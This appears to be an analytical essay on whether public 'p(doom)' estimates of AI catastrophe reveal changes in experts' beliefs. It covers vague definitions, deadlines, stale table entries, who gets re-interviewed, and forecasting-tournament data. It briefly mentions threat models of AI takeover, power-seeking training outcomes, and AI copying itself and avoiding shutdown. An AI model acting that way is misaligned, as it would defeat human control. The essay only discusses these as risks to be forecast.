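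Any of the three totals would be a reasonable answer to "What's your p(doom)?" But the odds at 46% are 3.4 times the odds at 20%. A reporter who was given 20% one year and 46% the next would think he had become far more worried, although he published both numbers on the same day.

A LessWrong reader nearly made this mistake after seeing Christiano give 20% in an earlier comment and then seeing a tweet that put him at 50%. The reader asked whether new evidence had changed his mind. Christiano replied that the earlier figure was for humans irreversibly losing control of AI, which he still put at 10% to 20%. The 50% was probably for humanity messing up its future, although the tweet described it as the chance of AI killing everyone. He added that he generally didn't know what people meant by p(doom).

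The opposite mistake is harder to spot. Suppose someone with Christiano's 2023 views told a reporter 46%, meaning the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in any way, and three years later told another reporter 46%, meaning the chance that most people die. Both articles would print the same number, even though the odds this person gave to mass death would have more than tripled.

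A vague question therefore makes both revisions and restatements weaker evidence of whether someone's belief has changed. If 30% of people with unchanged beliefs gave a different number because the question was vague, instead of the 5% in the earlier strong-pressure example, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.17 for a restatement and 1.33 for a revision, so an observer would learn little from either.

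### By when?

Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers ten years. To compare it with a 10% that covers some other period, we can convert both to a yearly risk. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over T years implies a yearly risk of

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% risk within 30 years is about 0.35% a year, and a 10% risk within ten years is about 1.05% a year. A researcher who said 10% in 2023 and meant 30 years, then said 10% in 2026 and meant ten, has tripled their estimate of the yearly risk. Their estimate for any ten-year period has gone from about 3.5% to 10%. This could be true of Hinton, who now thinks the danger is much closer than he used to but gives similar percentages.

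The risk presumably varies from year to year, since most people who worry about superintelligence expect very little danger until it exists and a lot soon afterwards. These yearly figures are therefore only averages, but they still show that "10%" without a deadline could mean very different things.

It also matters whether the deadline moves. If Hubinger says "more than 10% within the next decade" again in 2031, the decade will end in 2041 instead of 2036, and the yearly risk he implies will be the same. But if someone says in 2026 that there's a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, they imply a yearly risk of about 1.05%. If they repeat that number in 2031, with only five years left, the implied yearly risk doubles to about 2.1%. If they still believed the yearly risk was 1.05%, they should have lowered their number to about 5%. Repeating the number with a fixed date means the person has become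 more worried or hasn't recalculated.

Some people measure the risk from the arrival of human-level AI instead of from today. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky's book, quotes a 2011 answer from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He could give the same answer today even if he now expected human-level AI decades sooner. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period", which is compatible with almost any yearly risk.

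People can also give similar probabilities of extinction by a given date but very different probabilities of doom overall. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the Doom Debates podcast in August 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A commenter on LessWrong gave 10% for extinction by 2050 but 60% for doom, which is about 11 times Buterin's odds.

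Hubinger has also published older numbers, which a careless reader could compare with his 2026 estimate. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he recalled a presentation he had given almost two years earlier about three ways that training might produce an AI with dangerous goals:

- Training a large model only to predict text might do it, with a 5% to 10% chance of being a catastrophic problem.
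- Further training by reward might bring out a malicious character that the model had learned to imitate, at 10% to 15%.
- Heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, might favour AIs that seek power, at 20% to 25%.

We can't tell from these figures whether Hubinger became much less worried between 2024 and 2026. If the three problems were independent, the 2024 figures imply a 32% to 43% chance that at least one would be catastrophic, compared with "more than 10%" in 2026. But the two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 figures had no deadline and a catastrophic problem needn't kill every human.

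By late 2025 he had lowered the first of them to between 1% and 5%, because models trained only to predict text had continued to behave like predictors rather than agents with goals of their own. This is better evidence of a change in belief than most p(doom) comparisons, because he gave the old number, the new number and the reason, all for the same question. The revision would hardly have changed a p(doom), though, since the combined figure only falls to between 29% and 39%.

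### If someone builds it, and if nobody stops it

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarised Hubinger's view as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post, as Axios quoted it, didn't include that condition. He said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, but his 10% seems to allow for the chance that someone finds one. If the 10% applied only to a world without proper safeguards, his overall estimate could be lower.

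In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a 50% chance of doom *if* someone creates superintelligence. An overall p(doom) would multiply that 50% by the chance that someone does, then add any risk from weaker AI. Without that added risk, the overall figure would be 20% if superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving, and 45% if it has a 90% chance.

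Suppose the AI progress of the last three years convinced someone to raise their probability of superintelligence from 40% to 90%. If they kept saying 50% and were answering Irving's question, their overall odds of doom would have more than tripled. If they kept saying 20% and meant doom overall, they would have to believe that superintelligence was much safer than they used to think, since their probability of doom given superintelligence would have dropped from 50% to about 22%. So a constant p(doom) during rapid progress might mean that someone has become more optimistic about alignment.

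Assumptions about how people will respond to the danger matter just as much. When readers pressed Christiano in 2023, he said his 15% for a takeover by AI that people build would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent one, and that an eventual takeover might be 80% to 90% likely if nobody ever did. He called the ambiguity about what "no intervention" means "pretty serious".

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has a p(doom) of 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% is largely "we can pause". If governments agreed to a pause, he could lower his number a lot and still believe superintelligence was just as deadly. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to single p(doom)s for this reason. Someone might give a high number because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or that people could but won't. If everyone assumes that high numbers mean a catastrophe can't be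 prevented, people may give up on preventing one they could have stopped.

### Hinton's two numbers

In June 2024 Hinton told the AI evaluation group METR that he thought the risk was above 50%. His figure after taking other people's opinions into account was 10% to 20%. Forecasters call the first kind of number an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered view. A person can consistently hold both. A doctor might be fairly sure of a diagnosis, learn that four good colleagues disagree, and become much less sure without finding any mistake in her own reasoning.

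But journalists and campaigners can then choose which number to quote. Axios used the 10% to 20%, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the figure above 50%. PauseAI notes that Hinton recently said "kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%. He may have been answering different questions, even though the change reads like a big increase.

An all-things-considered number can also stay within the same range while the speaker's own view changes. If someone's own impression is 50%, they think everyone else averages 5%, and they give themselves a weight of 20%, their public number is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14%. If new evidence raises their own impression to 70%, which more than doubles the odds, the public number becomes 18%. Both 14% and 18% fit "10% to 20%". These weights are invented, and Hinton may not use any formula, but the public number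 of anyone who defers heavily to others will understate changes in their own view.

People who defer to others should also change their number when those others change their minds. A researcher who deferred to Anthropic's staff had a reason to raise their estimate when Hubinger and Marks spoke up in September 2026, even if neither offered a new argument. Deference becomes circular if the others are deferring too. *In partial defence of p(doom)* lists "weird outside-view cascades" among the bad effects of swapping these numbers. If Musk's figure is partly based on Hinton's, and Hinton's is partly based on everyone else's, the numbers could stay the same for years mainly because each person is deferring to the others.

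### Ranges and rounding

Someone who goes from 11% to 19% can keep saying "10% to 20%" truthfully, although their odds have nearly doubled. Other common answers allow much more:

| Stated estimate | Largest hidden change in odds |
| --- | --- |
| 20%, rounded to the nearest ten | ×1.9 |
| 10% to 20% | ×2.25 |
| 10% to 25% | ×3 |
| 5% to 50% | ×19 |
| 10% to 90% | ×81 |

The last of these is from Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. In 2023 an interviewer put their own p(doom) at probably more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said he would probably give that range too. He would have to retract it only if he became nearly certain in either direction.

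Speakers rarely explain what their range represents. It might cover several definitions of doom, as Aaronson's does, or their mood on different days, or a refusal to be more precise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is also on record at 10% to 90%, but he was criticizing overconfidence more than giving an estimate. He wrote in 2022 that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover outside those limits, assuming that transformative AI arrived very soon.

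Amodei's numbers are the hardest to interpret. His range of 10% to 25% is usually dated to 2023, and Scribner describes it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". In September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

He may have restated his view, since 25% was already in his 2023 range. He may have narrowed the range because he decided the lower numbers were too optimistic. Or he may have raised his estimate. If he believed the middle of the range in 2023, 17.5%, then moving to 25% multiplied his odds by about 1.6. If he believed a number below about 14%, his odds at least doubled.

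If "really, really badly" covers more outcomes than "catastrophic" did, Amodei could have become less worried about extinction while giving a higher number. So his move from a range to its top end is about equally poor evidence that his belief stayed the same and that it changed. Asking him where in the range he was in 2023 and which outcomes he was counting could settle most of the uncertainty.

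### What one probability leaves out

Even with an exact outcome, deadline and condition, a percentage doesn't show how much the speaker knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If asked how likely a star is, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you've seen have one. If asked how certain you are of a star, you might say 1/6, because you know of only one. If asked how plausible a star is, you might say 4/6, because the three unseen sides could have stars too. An interviewer who switches between "how likely", "how sure" and "how plausible" could therefore get 33%, 17% and 67% from someone whose beliefs haven't changed.

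Lohn suggests splitting a person's confidence into certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Their p(doom) is then C / (C + N). Someone with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does someone with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. A researcher could therefore start out nearly ignorant in 2023, learn a lot, and say 25% the whole time.

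Lohn proposes that interviewers keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. In repeated interviews, the answers could reveal a change that the percentage didn't. But Lohn admits that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. I = 0.996 is also a strange basis for any percentage, because the 25% comes entirely from the ratio of two very small amounts of evidence.

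In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues against giving any number. He says the public hears Hubinger's 10% as an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Axios similarly noted that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who says 10% to mean "I can't rule this out" has no reason to change the number until they can rule it out.

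The case for keeping p(doom) is that even rough numbers distinguish people who disagree a lot. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking employees of AI companies for their number. Someone who says less than 1% probably hasn't heard the arguments, while the conversation with someone who says 80% can move on to what they should do about the risk. The essay concedes that people mean different things by the term, but treats the number as a way to start talking about reasons.

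This defence seems right for large differences in belief. The odds at 50% are 99 times the odds at 1%, whereas switching between Christiano's outcomes changes his odds by a factor of 3.4, and switching from a 30-year deadline to a ten-year one changes them by a factor of about three. Only an extreme assumption, such as nobody ever trying to prevent a takeover, comes close to making a 99-fold difference. P(doom) is therefore enough to distinguish Andreessen's view from Yudkowsky's, whichever definition each of them has in mind. It is much less useful for checking whether one person's odds have doubled since 2023, because a different reading of the question could easily hide a change of that size or create the appearance of one.

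## Who is asked again, who falls silent, and whose old number is reprinted

Checking whether someone's odds have doubled since 2023 requires two answers from the same person. Public lists of p(doom)s have only one answer for most people, and it is often old.

One such list is an online table that volunteers edit. On December 5, 2026 it had 39 entries, with these dates:

| Date in the table | Entries |
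| --- | --- |
| 2026 | 5 |
| 2025 | 11 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| No date | 9 |

Half of the 30 dated entries were at least 22 months old. Only Hendrycks's row mentioned an earlier figure for the same person, so it was the only one where a reader could see that a number had changed.

A table of public p(doom) estimates keeps a person's last number after they stop giving one, whereas a survey would show a blank. Someone who has gone silent therefore looks the same in the table as someone whose estimate hasn't changed.

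### What the dates refer to

Some of the dates are misleading too. In the table, Shane Legg's 5% to 50% is dated May 23, 2025, but he gave that answer on LessWrong in 2011. The date is when an editor looked up the page. Andreessen's 0% is dated June 19, 2024, when an editor consulted a *New Yorker* article from that March. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% has the date of an October 2023 news article, although he had already published a one-in-ten estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

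Hinton's entry, by contrast, looks older than it should. It is dated June 2024, but he gave CNN the same 10% to 20% in August 2026. A reader who trusted the table would think Legg's estimate was almost a year newer than Hinton's, but Hinton's latest restatement came 15 years after Legg's answer. Amodei's row lists his 2023 range with the date of his 2025 interview.

The table dates Christiano's 50% to May 3, 2023, when a newspaper reported it. On October 7, 2026, an editor looked up his original post. If the table dated his entry the way it dates Legg's, the 2023 number would now look two months old.

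### Old numbers in new articles

The articles that followed Coxon's resignation relied heavily on figures like these. Scribner gave percentages for four people but indicated the age of only Hinton's, with the words "more recently". The other three were from Musk, Amodei and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. Musk's figure of around 20% dates from March 2024 or earlier.

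Yampolskiy's estimate appeared as 99.99%. He had posted 99.999999% in March 2024, and 99.9% appeared in a headline that June. The odds at the highest figure are about 100,000 times those at the lowest, but most readers would take all three to mean he is nearly certain. Because the 99.99% is undated, readers can't tell from it whether his belief has changed.

LeCun's entry in the online table is under 0.01%, with a note from 2024 that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Scribner quoted him as calling it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is a much weaker claim. Someone who gave nuclear war a 5% chance could say that while believing that AI had a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. LeCun probably picked another vivid comparison, but the table would show under 0.01% whether or not his estimate had changed.

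Scribner also linked to PauseAI's list of p(doom)s. Such lists cite news articles for many of their numbers, so a figure can go from an article to a list and then into another article without anyone asking the person who gave it whether they still believe it.

A reprint is slight evidence of unchanged belief, because a list would sometimes pick up a new number if there was one. In the earlier example with strong pressure, 40% of people whose beliefs had changed gave a different number when asked, as did 5% of people whose beliefs hadn't. If reporters go back to only 40% of people, and the list's editors notice half of the new numbers, the old number stays on the list for 92% of those who changed their minds and 99% of those who didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.92, or about 1.08, which raises an observer's probability that a person's belief is unchanged from 50% to 52%.

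### Christiano's new numbers

A list can also miss a change in the views of someone who speaks publicly. On November 9, 2026, Christiano opened a three-lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported this without a percentage. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quoted the lectures at greater length and included one. Christiano said that a takeover in that time was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, but he hoped the real risk was lower because governments might slow development down.

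He gave another number in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview released a week later. He said the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead.

Christiano therefore did give new numbers, but none of them answers quite the same question as his old ones:

| Year | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
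| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | AI takeover | None | None | 22% |
| 2023 | Takeover by AI that people build | None | No effort to prevent it | About 50% |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | None | 46% |
| 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | About 10% |

He has become more worried about the near future. He told Patel that the world had gone from facing "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" to a severe risk within six to 12 months. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

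His overall estimate has probably risen too. If he still put the total risk of a takeover at 22%, nearly half of it would have to fall within the next year, but he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk would come later.

It's harder to tell whether he now thinks superintelligence itself is more dangerous. He told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover in that year implies at least a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. That isn't far above 22%, so a large part of the change could be about timing. But his real figure could be a lot higher than 30%.

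One of Christiano's most alarming remarks is compatible with what he believed in 2023. Wells quoted him as telling the audience that, for most of them, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. About one in four Canadians dies of cancer. If someone had a 20% chance of dying in an AI accident, their chance of dying of cancer would be a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. Any probability above 20% would therefore make AI the more likely cause of death, and in 2023 Christiano already put the chance of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. The comparison is rough because the risk of cancer depends on age.

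On December 5 the online table still listed Christiano at his old 50% and described him by a former job at the US AI Safety Institute. Updating the number might have made the table more misleading. An editor who used the figure in Constantin's headline would have lowered his entry from 50% to 10% just when he was most worried. An editor who used the coin flip would have left it at 50%, which would have looked like a restatement. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", went further than either number, but in the passages quoted there, Christiano called it reasonably likely that many people would die *if* AI took over.

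### Whom interviewers go back to

At least 15 of the table's 39 entries come from a podcast or another recorded interview. Four of them come from Doom Debates, a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, has made "What's your p(doom)?" a recurring segment. Someone who gave a number to a newspaper in 2023 and doesn't go on podcasts could change their mind completely without the public finding out.

Interviewers also have reasons to prefer people whose views are easy to describe. They can rely on Hinton to warn about AI and on LeCun to dismiss the warnings. A researcher whose risk estimate has fallen from 80% to 30% is less useful in either role, so might get fewer invitations.

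Organisers choose speakers in a similar way. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the Toronto series brings leading AI safety researchers to a public audience. If Christiano had decided in 2026 that the danger was mostly imaginary, he would have been a surprising choice to give all three lectures. An equally large decrease in his worry might have led to a blog post instead of the lectures and several articles that his increased worry got him.

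But a change of mind can also be a good reason to invite someone. Doom Debates probably couldn't have based a title on Destiny's p(doom) if he had repeated his old number. If journalists mostly return to people they hear have changed their minds, the public record will make beliefs look less stable than they are.

### People who won't give a number

Some people refuse to give a p(doom) because they think it's a bad way to discuss AI risk. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people should usually avoid turning vague intuitions into numerical probabilities. He suggests asking instead what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Answers to that question could clearly show a change of mind, such as from wanting safety tests in 2023 to wanting a worldwide ban on superintelligence now, but a list of percentages would not include them.

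*Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends dropping the term, partly because it is unpersuasive. King argues that most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so a listener who hears them together is likely to reject both. He also thinks the term gives people who aren't worried about AI an easy target. With a general audience, he would rather say that AI is risky, or that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology.

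King wants people to take the danger more seriously, so his refusal to use the term doesn't mean he has stopped worrying. A researcher who gave 40% in 2023 and then took his advice might be more worried now and still never give another percentage.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused for nearly the opposite reason. The organisation AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, including him, to take a survey about the future of AI. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and decided not to answer because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine that could outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

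Dietterich's objections suggest that he might have given a low number, but he might also have given 5% and still disliked the question. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because, she told Scientific American, she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email asking for more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to have their opinions heard.

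Other people have jobs that make them careful about what they say. Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, gave an interview but stressed, according to Constantin, that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. Someone more cautious, or with a stricter employer, might have declined.

When a researcher stops giving numbers, readers can't tell whether their belief has changed, or in which direction. A researcher who becomes more worried might take a confidential job at an AI company or in government and stop talking to reporters. One who becomes less worried might move on to another subject. A third might believe what they did in 2023 and be sick of the question. A list of public estimates would still show the numbers all three gave in 2023.

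### What seven restatements say about 20 people

Suppose 20 people gave a p(doom) in 2023. By 2026, interviewers have asked eight of them again, and seven have given the same number. Someone who looks only at those eight will conclude that 88% of people haven't changed their beliefs.

Even if all eight answers are sincere, the share of the original 20 whose beliefs are unchanged could be anywhere from 35% to 95%. It is 35% (seven of 20) if the other 12 all changed their minds, and 95% (19 of 20) if none of them did.

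In general, if *n* people gave numbers, *m* of them answered again and *r* of those restated, the share with unchanged beliefs is between

*r* / *n* and (*r* + *n* − *m*) / *n*

The gap between the two limits is (*n* − *m*) / *n*, the share of people who haven't answered again, which here is 60 percentage points. Another hundred interviews with the same eight people wouldn't narrow it, but interviewing four of the other 12 once each would narrow it to 40 points.

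An observer can get a single figure only by assuming something about the missing 12:

| Assumption about the 12 | Share of the 20 with unchanged beliefs |
| --- | --- |
| All changed | 35% |
| Half changed | 65% |
| They changed as often as the eight did | 88% |
| None changed | 95% |

The 88% figure depends on the third assumption, which is plausible only if the reasons for asking or answering are unrelated to whether someone changed their mind.

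Restated numbers can mislead even when everyone is sincere. Suppose 20 people have given public risk numbers, and ten have since changed their minds. Interviewers get answers from seven of the people who didn't change, who all restate their numbers, but from only one of those who did, who gives a new number. An observer sees seven restatements in eight answers, although half of the group changed their minds.

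The limits are lower if some people restate a number they no longer believe. Under the strong pressure in the earlier example, an observer who starts at 50% should be 61% confident that each person who restated a number has an unchanged belief, and 11% confident that the person who revised does. The expected number of people with unchanged beliefs among the eight is then about 4.4 instead of seven, so the share for the whole group is between 22% and 82%.

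The same method gives very wide limits for the survey that Dietterich turned down. According to Scientific American, 2,778 people took part, and half of them put the chance of AI causing extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more. Among all the roughly 20,000 people invited, the share who would have given that answer could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The real share is probably nowhere near either limit, but the answers alone can't rule them out.

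### When silence makes a restatement more convincing

If people who change their minds tend to fall silent, a restatement is better evidence that the speaker's belief is unchanged. In the earlier examples, everyone answered when asked. Suppose instead that 60% of people with unchanged beliefs give another interview, but only 30% of people with changed beliefs do. Under strong pressure, someone whose belief is unchanged then has a 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 chance of restating the old number, and someone whose belief has changed has a 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 chance. The likelihood ratio doubles from 1.58 to 3.17, and an observer who starts out 50% confident that the belief is unchanged ends up 76% confident instead of 61%.

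If Hinton had doubts about his range, he could have declined some interviews about AI risk. He keeps accepting them, which is slight evidence that he still believes the range.

On the same assumptions, silence is weak evidence that someone *has* changed their mind. 70% of the people who changed their minds stay silent, compared with 40% of those who didn't, so an observer who starts at 50% should become 64% confident of a change. But this relies entirely on the guess that people who changed their minds are half as likely to talk. If people stop giving interviews because they have new jobs or too much email, silence is equally common in both groups and isn't evidence either way.

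A restatement can therefore be decent evidence of whether the person making it has changed their mind, but the share of restatements in newspapers is a very poor guide to whether everyone else has.

### What economists do when forecasters come and go

Economists have the same problem with surveys that collect new numbers from professional forecasters every quarter. Some forecasters skip rounds or leave, and others join, so the average can change even if nobody changes their opinion.

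Suppose five people put p(doom) at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, which average 33%. The person at 80% stops answering, and a newcomer says 10%. The average drops to 19%, and a journalist could report that experts are calming down, although nobody has changed their mind.

A stable average can hide a change just as easily. Suppose the four people who remain raise their estimates from 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% to 10%, 20%, 35% and 67%, so that each has at least doubled their odds. If the newcomer says 33%, the average is still 33%.

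Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an American survey of economic predictions. They recommended following each forecaster's predictions over time or, if an average is needed for simplicity, calculating it for a fixed group of forecasters.

Turnover can be very high even among professional forecasters. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's version of the survey since it began, and that over half of them don't participate regularly. Those who took part more often tended to make smaller errors, which suggests that the gaps aren't random. Membership was also especially unstable during economic stress, when people most wanted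 forecasts. Something similar may have happened with AI risk in September 2026, when a dramatic week brought new people like Hubinger into the lists.

A simple way to fill a gap is to reuse the forecaster's last answer, as a list of p(doom)s does. Johnson and colleagues object that this ignores new information. *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters* (2023) tested several methods on American forecasts of GDP, inflation and unemployment, and found that neither reusing the previous value nor leaving the gaps empty performed particularly well.

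Johnson and colleagues instead use the answers of forecasters who did respond to estimate what a missing forecaster would probably say now. If two people's forecasts have usually moved together and one of them skips a round, the other's new forecast is a clue to what the absent one thinks. For p(doom), this would mean using Christiano's recent statements to guess whether Hendrycks has changed his mind.

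Johnson and colleagues' method wouldn't work yet for p(doom)s. They had nearly 25 years of quarterly forecasts to learn from, and they concentrated on the 16 forecasters who had answered most often. Hardly anyone has given more than three or four p(doom)s, usually in answer to different questions, so nobody knows whose estimates move together.

Following a fixed group would be much easier. A newspaper could ask all 39 people in the online table the same question each autumn, with the same deadline, and print "declined" or "no reply" next to the names of those who didn't give a number.

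## What anonymous and repeated surveys show about belief

Even if a newspaper printed new numbers from all 39 people next to their names, readers couldn't tell whether someone had repeated a number because they still believed it or to keep up appearances. Surveys that don't publish names can help, because if publicity keeps people from changing their public numbers, estimates that nobody can trace to a person should change more.

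People can revise their estimates in an anonymous survey without risking their reputations, because nobody can identify their old and new numbers and quote them side by side. These surveys also usually have no interviewer to read out a famous old figure and no editor to decide whose new figure is news.

People who answer anonymously still remember what they wrote last time. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, even writing an answer on a pad that nobody else could read made students less likely to follow the group. Repeated anonymous surveys also suffer from attrition, meaning that some respondents drop out between rounds. Someone who has changed their mind can ignore a second questionnaire, just as they can ignore a reporter's email.

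In the earlier example with strong pressure, 60% of people whose beliefs had changed repeated their old number. If anonymity cut that to 30%, the likelihood ratio of a restatement would rise from 1.58 to about 3.2, and an observer who started at 50% would end up 76% confident that the belief was unchanged.

The cleanest comparison would ask the same people for their numbers twice in public and twice in private, but nobody seems to have done this for AI risk. Existing studies can show roughly how often informed people's beliefs about AI change, which an observer needs to estimate before hearing a restatement. Because these studies mostly followed people who aren't famous for a p(doom), they can't show what Hinton or Amodei believes.

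### Months of argument with little movement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. The participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

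The specialists and superforecasters didn't change each other's estimates much. At the end, the median specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2%.

Estimates on some other subjects did change. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold over the tournament, and both groups' estimates for natural pathogens fell about as much. So participants weren't simply repeating their initial estimates.

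Attrition makes this a little less certain. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts who answered the first survey answered the last one, so their new median could reflect who left. Among superforecasters, 73 of 89 stayed, so departures are a less likely explanation for a tenfold drop.

Karger and colleagues found the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They thought it made more sense if people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly about distant events, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

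If this explanation is right, the participants did keep their beliefs, but partly for bad reasons. The extreme long-run forecasts may have a more innocent explanation, however. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be deadly but is decades away should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the century.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Their median estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 hardly changed:

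| Group | Start | End | Change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | ×0.75 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | ×1.2 |

Neither median's odds came close to doubling or halving. Many participants also said the arguments they heard during the project weren't the reason they updated.

Laziness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Fear of public embarrassment isn't a very good explanation either, because the institute's data package, *adversarial-collab*, lists the forecasts under aliases. But the participants knew one another from the calls, so a concerned participant who moved to 1% might have had to explain the change to ten allies.

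A reader of the institute's summary suggested another pressure, which an alias can't remove. The reader argued that superforecasters would have little to lose by deciding that the risk was 2% or 3%, while people who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they're right. That's plausible, but the medians give it little support, because the concerned group moved proportionally slightly further towards the sceptics than the sceptics moved towards them.

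The participants also expected to keep disagreeing. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their beliefs about the risk as much as possible. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But they forecast that the answer to one of their top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. A surprising answer could still change their beliefs a lot.

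Someone with views like theirs who gives the same number in 2026 as in 2023 may therefore be doing what they would have predicted. They could also have changed their mind about something important without changing their number. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. A sceptic who moved that date three centuries earlier, to 2150, could still give 0.12% for a catastrophe by 2100.

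The tournament took place before GPT-4 was released and the collaboration just after, and both lasted only months. They are good evidence that argument alone rarely changes the minds of people who have already taken a side, but hardly any evidence of how the next three years of AI progress affected those people's beliefs.

### Who moves after hearing the arguments

People new to the subject change their beliefs more. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments and counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions.

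In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report an anonymous poll that the audience answered before and after the event. The poll asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people, of whom 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one afterward and six chose a lower one.

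| How much they already knew | People | Higher | Same | Lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The more people knew, the less likely they were to change their answer. Everyone on the public list of p(doom)s has presumably heard Soares's arguments before, so it would be normal for them to give the same number after another hour of debate, even with no reputation at stake.

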